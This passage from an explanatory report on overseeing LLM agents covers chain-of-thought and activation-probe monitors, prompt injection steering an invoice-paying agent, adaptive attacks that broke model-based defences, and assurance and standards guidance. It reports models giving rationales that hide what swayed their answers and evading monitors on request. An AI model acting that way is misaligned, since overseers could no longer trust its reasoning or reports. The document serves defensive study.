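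In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), giving the monitor access to an agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent openly mentioned a hidden side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The researchers still gave the monitor only the agent's actions in their main setting, because reasoning may be unavailable or misleading.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that saw only the models' actions scored much lower overall than monitors that saw the reasoning. With one model, though, the action-only score ranged from 95.6% on legal judgements to 4.2% on health questions. How much a monitor can learn from actions alone depends heavily on the task, and it would probably score near the bottom of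 that range when judging a payment that looks correct.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported on 3 September that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no revision of this finding.

Most of the decline comes from short reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra more often writes an empty or nearly empty chain of thought, and that the gap between the models mostly closes when their chains are equally long. The gap did not close in a test that adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. This closely resembles run B, because a monitor would see a sensible argument and no sign that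 the opinion had influenced the answer.

In the same test, the monitor without the reasoning unexpectedly did better on Astra, because Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. A company that can read both the reasoning and the final answers should do so, though Astra generally scored lower than Sol even with the monitor that received everything.

OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought on request and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. It stresses that these tests were mostly adversarial, and that its other evaluations found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. The ordinary results matter more for steering, because the agent in run B has no instruction to hide anything and may simply not mention the email.

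### When the reasoning cites the email

Suppose the agent does mention it: "The warehouse system has no record yet, but the supplier's email states that the warehouse confirmed delivery. The condition is met." This is an honest account of what it did. A monitor that has the company's exact instruction can flag that only the warehouse system counts, but one whose task description is "pay invoices for delivered goods" will probably accept the agent's conclusion.

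The monitor may also read the email and accept it for the same reason the agent did. Hiding the email from the monitor helps only partly, because the agent has just repeated the email's claim. It may be better to ask the monitor a narrow question, such as which source established that the goods had arrived, and have ordinary software check the answer against the company's list of accepted sources. Finding that fact in the text is easier for the monitor than judging whether the payment is reasonable.

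If the agent writes only "Delivery confirmed, amount within the limit, paying now", the narrow question has no answer, and the text could equally have come from run A. The company could hold every payment for which the agent names no source in its reasoning, but if the model often writes very little, the company could end up holding most payments.

Reasoning that often omits the cause can still be worth reading. In the earlier example, 1% of payments are steered, and the action alone leaves the estimate at 1%. Suppose the reasoning cites a supplier as proof of delivery in 60% of steered payments and 1% of sound ones, and the monitor flags every payment with such a citation. Out of 10,000 payments, it flags 60 steered and 99 sound ones, so a flagged payment has about a 38% chance of being steered. It misses the other 40 steered payments, which leaves an unflagged payment with about a 0.4%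 chance. The company should therefore act on a flag but keep its other checks when there is none.

### Task drift in activations

A monitor can use a model's activations even when the agent writes nothing. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used them to detect task drift, which they define as a model deviating from the user's instructions because of instructions in outside data. They recorded the activations at the last word fragment of the prompt twice, first with only the user's task and then with the outside text added. They trained a probe, here a linear classifier, on the difference between the two recordings to distinguish clean text from text with an added instruction.

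The study covered six models and used a purpose-built dataset of over 500,000 examples. The probes scored above 0.99 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing would score 0.5. The test set included jailbreaks and malicious instructions, neither of which appeared in training. But the examples were mostly a question and a retrieved passage, which is much simpler than the context of an agent thirty steps into a task.

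Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, extended the idea to agents. They ran eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo and recorded activations just before each reply. They trained probes to identify directly which states follow a tool result containing an injection, rather than to compare the state before and after reading. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training.

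The activations often contained information that the reasoning lacked. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected injected text, and found two common failures. Either the agent never mentioned the risk in its reasoning, or it recognised the risk there and went ahead anyway. When the reasoning contained an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

They used this to build a defence. When the probe's score passes a threshold, software inserts a short warning at the start of the agent's reasoning and keeps it there for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3-8B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, and Qwen3.5-27B slightly fewer. Inserting the warning on every turn gave similar protection but lowered task completion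 from 65.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 92.4% to 82.4% for Qwen3.5-27B.

### What the probes learn

A high AUROC does not necessarily mean that a probe detects prompt injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier on seven numbers describing a conversation, such as the step reached and the length of the latest tool result. The classifier did not use the model's activations or the meaning of the text, yet its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so a probe can score well by detecting either pattern.

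They then built harmless cases that match the attacks more closely and trained a new probe with similar examples. The table gives the percentage of harmless cases that each probe flagged at its default threshold. Each figure is the median over six models and covers only applications used for training.

| Harmless case | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
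| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same moment in the same task, without the injection | 80 | 59 | 17 |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98 | 95 | 11 |
| Ordinary instruction to a human reader | 90 | 81 | 33 |

The standard probe follows the method of Dong and colleagues, so their results warrant some caution. They kept whole applications out of training, but this doesn't remove a shortcut that appears in every application. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Fomin, whose probes partly learned to recognise which dataset an example came from and did much worse on a dataset left out of training.

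Companies use probes as a cheap first filter and send whatever they flag to a slower check, so each false alarm costs money. Kale and Vishwanath consider a million tool results, of which 1% carry an attack. At the default threshold, the standard probe sends about 315,000 results to the second check, while their probe sends 74,000. At one second per result, the second check would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with theirs. At least 64,000 of the 74,000 are still false alarms, since only 10,000 results carry an attack.

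A stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, is more practical. At this threshold, their probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, against 79% for the standard probe. Most of this gain came from the better classifier, which reached 91% without the matched data. In new applications, the figures were 82% and 80%.

A probe that reads activations does not always catch more attacks than a filter that reads text. When Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds using traffic from new applications, a simple word-based filter caught 87% of successful attacks in those applications and their probe caught 74%. When they kept the thresholds from the training applications, the filter caught only 38% and the probe caught 82%.

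A company that rents a closed model can't read its activations, though the developer can. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results across many of its products. Dong and colleagues also fed other models' transcripts to Qwen3-8B and found that Qwen3-8B's probe did about as well as each model's own probe. A company could therefore monitor a closed agent by running a probe on a small open model that reads the same text.

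### Probes and the supplier's email

None of these probes is likely to catch run B. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text containing a request for the agent to do something its user didn't ask for, and the supplier's email contains no request. Training on harmless notices probably makes their probe less likely to flag the email. The comparison by Abdelnabi and colleagues is also unlikely to catch it, because the agent's task is still to pay invoices after it reads the email.

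Dong and colleagues tested which statements best explained their probes' scores by measuring how strongly each model agreed with each statement. For two Qwen models, the best match was a statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For several others, it was a statement about the risk of being influenced by injected or embedded instructions. A factual claim such as "The warehouse confirmed delivery" contains no directive or instruction.

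The labels in both 2026 studies also record only whether the agent had just read an injection, not whether it obeyed. An agent that reads an injection and ignores it should therefore trigger the same alarm as one that follows it. For judging whether a payment was sound, the alarm is closer to a source label than to evidence that the injection influenced the agent.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) examines whether earlier probes, which could detect when a model had mistakenly chosen the wrong tool or argument, still work when an attacker causes the error. Even if they do, they would be of limited use in run B, where the tool, payee and amount are all correct. A probe for truthfulness might not help either, since an agent that has accepted the email may represent the delivery as confirmed.

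The company could train its own probe on pairs of payments that differ only in whether the warehouse or the supplier confirmed the delivery. Matching the pairs this way should help keep the probe from relying on other differences between the payments. The company would need to test whether activations reliably reveal who confirmed the delivery, and checking the delivery record in the payment service would be simpler.

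### Behavioural drift scores

A few security vendors score whole sessions. Forrester describes products that compare an agent's current behaviour with a baseline of its past behaviour and can stop the run partway if the two differ too much. Forrester gives no detection or false alarm rates. Such a score might catch the agent that was looking for the cheapest cloud host if it began to devote more steps to migration times than to prices.

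In run B, the agent opens an invoice, queries the warehouse, reads an email and pays. This sequence is ordinary, so a baseline that covers only the sequence of tools would not flag it. A baseline that also includes the tools' results could flag a payment made after an empty answer from the warehouse, if such payments are rare. If the agent was already accepting suppliers' emails when the vendor recorded the baseline, payments like the one in run B are part of its normal behaviour and the score stays low.

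## Evidence that an agent's decisions are sound

Suppose the invoice company has installed several of these checks, and an auditor asks why it trusts the agent with its money. The company could answer with an assurance case, a document that engineers use to justify relying on systems such as railway signals. It contains a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

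The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the company claims that a payment depended on the warehouse system's answer, and offers a log showing that the agent queried that system before paying. The unstated argument is that an agent that queries the warehouse also acts on the answer. Run B is a counterexample, because the agent queried the warehouse, got no record and paid anyway. A log of that run would also show a query before the payment.

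### Three claims about one payment

For the $9,400 payment on invoice 4471, the company needs three separate claims:

- **Permission:** the agent may make this payment.
- **Sources:** information entitled to decide the payment did decide it.
- **Correctness:** the company owed this supplier this amount.

The argument for permission is that the payment service rejects any payment that is over $10,000 or goes to a supplier not on the register, that it accepted this request, and that only the agent can use the agent's credential. For sources, the company might argue that its program pays only if the warehouse system returns a delivery record, and that only warehouse clerks can create one. If suppliers can upload delivery notices to the same system, this argument fails even though every log is accurate. The payment is correct only if the goods arrived, the price matches the contract and nobody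 has already paid the invoice.

None of these claims implies another. If a pallet is scanned wrongly, a payment can be permitted and based on the right source but still be incorrect. If the goods in run B did arrive, the payment is correct even though it was based on the wrong source.

| Evidence | Permission | Sources | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log of the check on register and limit | Yes | No | No |
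| Warehouse record fetched by the payment service | Yes, if the service requires one | Yes | Usually, unless a clerk made a mistake |
| Manager's signed approval | Yes, where the rules require one | No | Weak, if the manager read only a summary |
| Source labels on the payment request | No | Yes, if the labels are right | No |
| Re-runs without the supplier's email | No | Yes, for that email | No |
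| The agent's written reasoning | No | Partly, because it may omit a source | No |
| Stock count and signed contract | No | No | Yes |
| The agent's closing report | No | No | No |

The closing report in the last row is often true, but it is weak evidence because the agent would write the same report in both runs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and keeping logs in the receiving system, where the agent cannot change them. He has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sound.

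### The Belief-Intention-Permission framework

Software that has to decide within milliseconds whether to allow a payment can't easily use a table of separate claims. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) propose combining the evidence into one number. Their Belief-Intention-Permission framework divides an agent's work into what it believes about the world, what it intends to do and what the system permits. They think static permissions fail because an agent keeps the same access after bad information has corrupted its beliefs.

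Their formula, which they call the safety margin ratio, is:

ratio = (trust in beliefs × trust in intention) ÷ risk of the action

The agent acts alone above an upper threshold. The system blocks the action below a lower threshold and asks the user in between. Suppose a belief based on the warehouse's record has a trust value of 0.9 and one based on the supplier's email has 0.5. Trust in the intention is 0.9 and the risk is 0.6 in both runs.

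run A: (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ 0.6 = 1.35

run B: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 0.6 = 0.75

With thresholds of 1.2 and 1.0, the agent pays in run A and the system blocks the payment in run B. An ordinary permission check could not distinguish the two runs, so this is an improvement, provided the software can identify the belief's source.

### Where the trust values would come from

Shi and colleagues calculate each value from component scores. Trust in beliefs is the product of the source's reliability, the model's certainty and the consistency of the model's conclusions when it reasons through the same question several times. Trust in the intention is the product of trust in the tool and the expected safety of the data the tool will return. Risk is the highest of three scores, which measure how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread.

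They suggest ways to measure most of these. The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words indicate its certainty. A tool gets a higher score if different models call it consistently. More complex data from an outside tool gets a lower score, because a complicated web page has more room for a hidden instruction. The effort needed to restore the earlier state measures how hard an action is to undo.

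In run B, only the source's reliability can lower the ratio. Certainty and consistency would not help, because the supplier's email is so clear that the agent may be certain the goods arrived and reach the same conclusion every time.

Measuring a source's reliability by how often it is right leaves out whether the source is entitled to decide. Suppose the company compares 1,000 emails from suppliers about deliveries with its stock and finds that 970 were true. Trust in the supplier's email would then be 0.97, and the ratio in run B would rise to about 1.46, higher than in run A. But the company still doesn't want a supplier to confirm its own deliveries, even though most suppliers are honest.

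The company could instead set the value by policy, as the framework does when it ranks an authenticated user's instructions above unverified outside content. But then 0.5 is a judgement, and the result is sensitive to it. With the other values fixed, the agent pays unattended if trust in its beliefs is at least 0.8, and few companies could measure trust precisely enough to defend a distinction between 0.78 and 0.82.

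Multiplying the trust components also causes problems. If all five are 0.9, their product is 0.59 and the ratio at a risk of 0.6 is 0.98, so the system blocks an action that scored well on everything. Adding a sixth component, even at 0.9, would lower the ratio further. Low risk can also make up for a bad source. If a small payment has a risk of 0.3, the supplier's email gives a ratio of 1.5 and the agent pays. A company might accept that for tiny amounts, but it should make that decision openly, not as a side effect of a formula.

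Shi and colleagues apply the ratio to two cases, using values they assigned by hand. The first is reconstructed from December 2025 reports that the Doubao AI phone's agent tapped the screen so fast while trying to buy tickets that services such as WeChat and Alipay froze users' accounts. The second is a simulated attack in which an advertisement contains hidden instructions for an agent to transfer money. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.027, far below the safe thresholds of 1.2 and 1.5.

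These results are less informative than they look. The phone case has a risk of 0.9, so reaching 1.2 would need a combined trust of 1.08, and the transfer has a risk of 1.0, so reaching 1.5 would need 1.5. If trust cannot exceed 1, no action at those risk levels could pass, however good its sources. That might be intended if every such action should go to a person, but then the trust values do not affect whether the agent may act alone. The components also change meaning, since in the phone case the score for the safety of returned data measures how human the tapping looks.

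The framework is more useful as a checklist. Shi and colleagues found that existing defences focus on beliefs and intentions and neglect the point where the system grants permission. They want permission decisions to take account of where data came from and how certain the model is. A company can check sources with a simple rule, such as "no payment without a warehouse record", without using trust values.

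### What the undecidability argument rules out

Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for distrusting fixed permissions. They argue that no verifier can correctly determine in advance, for every agent, whether it will ever violate a given set of permissions.

The proof uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. It works like this:

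1. Assume that a perfect verifier exists.
2. Take any program and any input for it.
3. Build an agent that ignores outside instructions, simulates the program on that input and performs a forbidden deletion only if the simulated program stops.
4. Give this agent to the verifier.

The program stops if the verifier returns "unsafe" and runs forever if the verifier returns "safe". The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such verifier exists.

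The proof holds for an idealised agent with unlimited time and memory, but a real agent has neither. If its harness ends every run after 500 steps, the agent can't simulate a program indefinitely, and an evaluator could in principle determine what it does by trying every input. There are far too many inputs to do this in practice, so the step limit weakens the theorem without making verification easy.

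A more important gap is between certifying an agent and controlling it. Suppose the file system refuses every request to delete the root folder. The agent in the proof can still simulate its program for any length of time, but if the program stops and the agent tries to delete the folder, the attempt fails. The file system can easily recognise the request when it arrives, so it doesn't have to predict whether the agent will make it. If every route to the folder is covered, no agent can delete it, including agents that no verifier could classify.

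Shi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that a check on the current step can miss a danger that appears later, such as when an agent lists the files in a folder and then deletes them. Predicting the whole sequence would raise the halting problem again. But a check can allow the listing and refuse the deletion when the agent requests it. If every step is harmless alone and only the combination is forbidden, the check needs a record of earlier steps but still doesn't need to predict later ones.

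Their argument is stronger against filters for prompt injection. A perfect filter would have to determine whether an arbitrary text changes what the agent does, and Rice's theorem makes such questions about behaviour undecidable in general. Developers can still build imperfect filters, or avoid the question by keeping untrusted text away from the decision, as CaMeL does. The theorem also does not rule out verifiers that sometimes return "don't know", or methods that cover only a restricted class of agents, such as those whose plans are short programs.

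The payment service can easily determine whether a delivery record exists if someone has programmed it to check, so undecidability is not what makes run B hard to stop. The company should therefore avoid claiming in the assurance case that it has verified the agent. It can instead claim that the payment service refuses any payment without a delivery record, and support this by inspecting and testing a small piece of ordinary code.

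### What 300 clean tests support

Some of the agent's decisions have no rule that ordinary code can enforce, so the company has to test them. Suppose it runs 300 independent trials with simulated invoices and the agent makes no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be above zero. An agent with failure rate *p* passes all 300 trials with probability (1 − *p*)^300, and the 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

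(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would mean 100 failures in 10,000 payments. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one failure in 10,000 payments would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

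This only works if the trials are independent. If the company wrote ten scenarios and reworded each 30 times, and the agent always treats rewordings alike, the company has effectively run ten trials. With no failures in ten trials, it can only conclude that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The trials also have to include cases where the agent should refuse to pay. If the goods arrived in all 300 trials, the careless agent that pays every invoice gets a perfect score.

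Random sampling from past invoices can miss the same problem. Suppose 1% of the company's invoices come with a false claim about delivery, and the agent believes every one. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random trials because the sample may contain no false claims. The company would learn far more by running all 300 trials on false claims, since a clean result would put the failure rate on such claims below 1%. Of 10,000 payments, 100 would involve false claims, and the company could expect at most about one failure among them. It would have to test the other 9,900 payments separately, because these trials don't cover them.

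All of these limits apply only to inputs like those in the test, so a supplier with a different approach could invalidate them.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

An agent's average failure rate on a fixed set of test emails is a poor guide to a dishonest supplier's chances of fooling it, because the supplier can try different wordings until one works. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of fooling the agent, a supplier that tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. It can then keep using that wording, and the agent's failure rate on its emails may be close to 100%.

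Adaptive testing imitates an attacker who changes the attacks in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

It matters whether a defence relies on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker program, built on a language model, that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every configuration that relied on the model eventually broke. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret.

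The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The formula that would give a limit of 0.02% (three divided by 15,000) does not apply, because the attacker built new attacks from old ones and the trials were therefore not independent. The result also applies better to secrets than to payments, because code can search a response for a known secret but could not recognise the payment request in run B as wrong.

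Defences that check actions outside the model, such as CaMeL, have had less of this kind of testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for it, using AgentDojo's 629 security cases and a second benchmark. The attacker knows the policy, optimises its text against the monitor, forges source labels where it can influence them, and tries to persuade whoever grants endorsements. Testers record how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does, how much delay the monitor adds, and how often the defence requests an endorsement.

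Counting endorsement requests is a good idea, because a defence can get a good attack score by sending every hard case to a person who then approves it. Tests of the invoice agent should also let the attacker make false statements without giving any instructions, because otherwise even a strong result would leave run B untested.

### Reporting how the agent reached its decision

Most published tests report whether the agent completed the task and whether an attack succeeded. A test based on these outcomes would count run B as a success if the goods did arrive, because the agent paid the right amount to the right supplier.

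Wu and colleagues, who described the Authorization-Execution Gap, propose that each paper about an agent with substantial freedom to act include a short "authorization-safety report" that covers the process too. The report would list which of five checks the system has, which it lacks and what evidence the developers collected at each. If the agent departed from what its principal authorised, the report should also identify where the problem began, if the evidence shows it. The table applies the five checks to the invoice agent.

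| Check | When it happens | What the company could report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation completeness | Before planning | Whether the agent asks what to do if the warehouse system is down |
| Authority attribution | When outside content enters a decision | How often the agent treats a supplier's text as the company's instruction |
| Scope compliance | Before an action takes effect | How many payments the service refused for lack of a delivery record |
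| Provenance preservation | When the agent saves something to memory | How many saved notes still name the supplier as their source |
| Recomposition authorization | When one agent hands work to another | Whether the combined result still meets every condition |

Wu and colleagues want the checks to provide enough evidence at each point to decide whether the agent should continue, pause or ask someone. They don't expect the checks to recover exactly what the principal meant, but they don't want the system to silently let the agent act in doubtful cases. They accept that restricted workflows and human approval reduce risk, but argue that neither guarantees the agent stays within its authority once it has read outside content or passed work on.

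The proposal is modest enough that developers might adopt it, but they would mainly have to report whether a check exists. A company could truthfully report an authority attribution check that misses half of all cases. Each entry should include the check's failure rate and the number of trials used to measure it.

The five checks also don't cover run B, because authority attribution treats both the supplier's email and the warehouse record as outside content. The company would need to add a check of which sources the agent accepted for which questions. Scope compliance would cover run B only if the company had included the delivery record among the limits being tested.

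### What OWASP and NIST ask for

An auditor may also want to know whether the company follows recognised guidance. OWASP (2025) describes its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* as a peer-reviewed list of the most critical security risks for agents, with practical guidance on reducing them. More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to it. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The recommended measures include operational limits, strict input validation, least privilege, human oversight and threat modelling before deployment.

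Least agency limits what an agent can decide as well as its permissions. The invoice agent may need permission to pay, but it doesn't need to decide what counts as proof of delivery, and taking that decision away would prevent run B. Strict input validation is less promising, because the supplier's email is an ordinary, well-formed message. A list of risks can help a company find claims missing from its assurance case, but following the list is not evidence that any of the claims is true.

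NIST's work concentrates on identity and permission. Its paper *Back to the Future* warns against lending agents a person's credentials, using long-lived keys and granting broad access. If the invoice agent logs in as a clerk, the payment log cannot show which of them made a payment, which makes even the permission claim hard to support. The paper also warns that frequent approval requests train people to click "allow" without thinking, so an approval from a manager who handles 200 requests a day is weaker evidence than one from a manager who handles five.

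The project behind this advice started from questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) about how agents might convey the intent of their actions, and how organisations can ensure that agents log actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof way. But in run B, the agent could honestly record that it intended to pay for delivered goods. A tamper-proof log would preserve that statement but would not make it better evidence about the delivery.

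Booth and colleagues propose tracking where prompts and input data come from, so that organisations can use this information when deciding what an agent may do. This proposal is the most relevant item for the claim about sources, but it was one possible area of work in a draft that set no requirements. The initial project covers agents inside organisations and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources.

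On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the February paper had drawn more than 600 responses. Under the tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that can be revoked. People should be involved when the stakes are high. Systems should keep a record of actions that the agent cannot alter, and should separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide with worked examples.

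Most of this supports the permission claim. A company could satisfy every tenet in that summary and still have an agent that accepts suppliers' claims about deliveries without checking them. That focus is reasonable for a project on identity, but "we follow NIST's tenets" would not adequately answer an auditor's question about run B.

US guidance on AI incidents has a different gap, because its definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published practices for incidents involving "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though deployers can use it too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes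 significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The document treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed.

That makes sense for researchers who want to distinguish an agent's own misconduct from an outside attack. For the invoice company, though, a report of no control incidents could leave out every payment caused by an injected instruction. Run B is harder to classify, because the supplier's email influenced the agent without instructing it. A company that keeps its own count should include any payment decided by the wrong source, whether or not the email contained an instruction.

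In January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* also invited evidence on how to measure the security of AI agents, including against risks that arise without an attacker. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its log-management guide to cover provenance and forensic evidence. Until it does, each company must decide which sources to record when an agent makes a payment.
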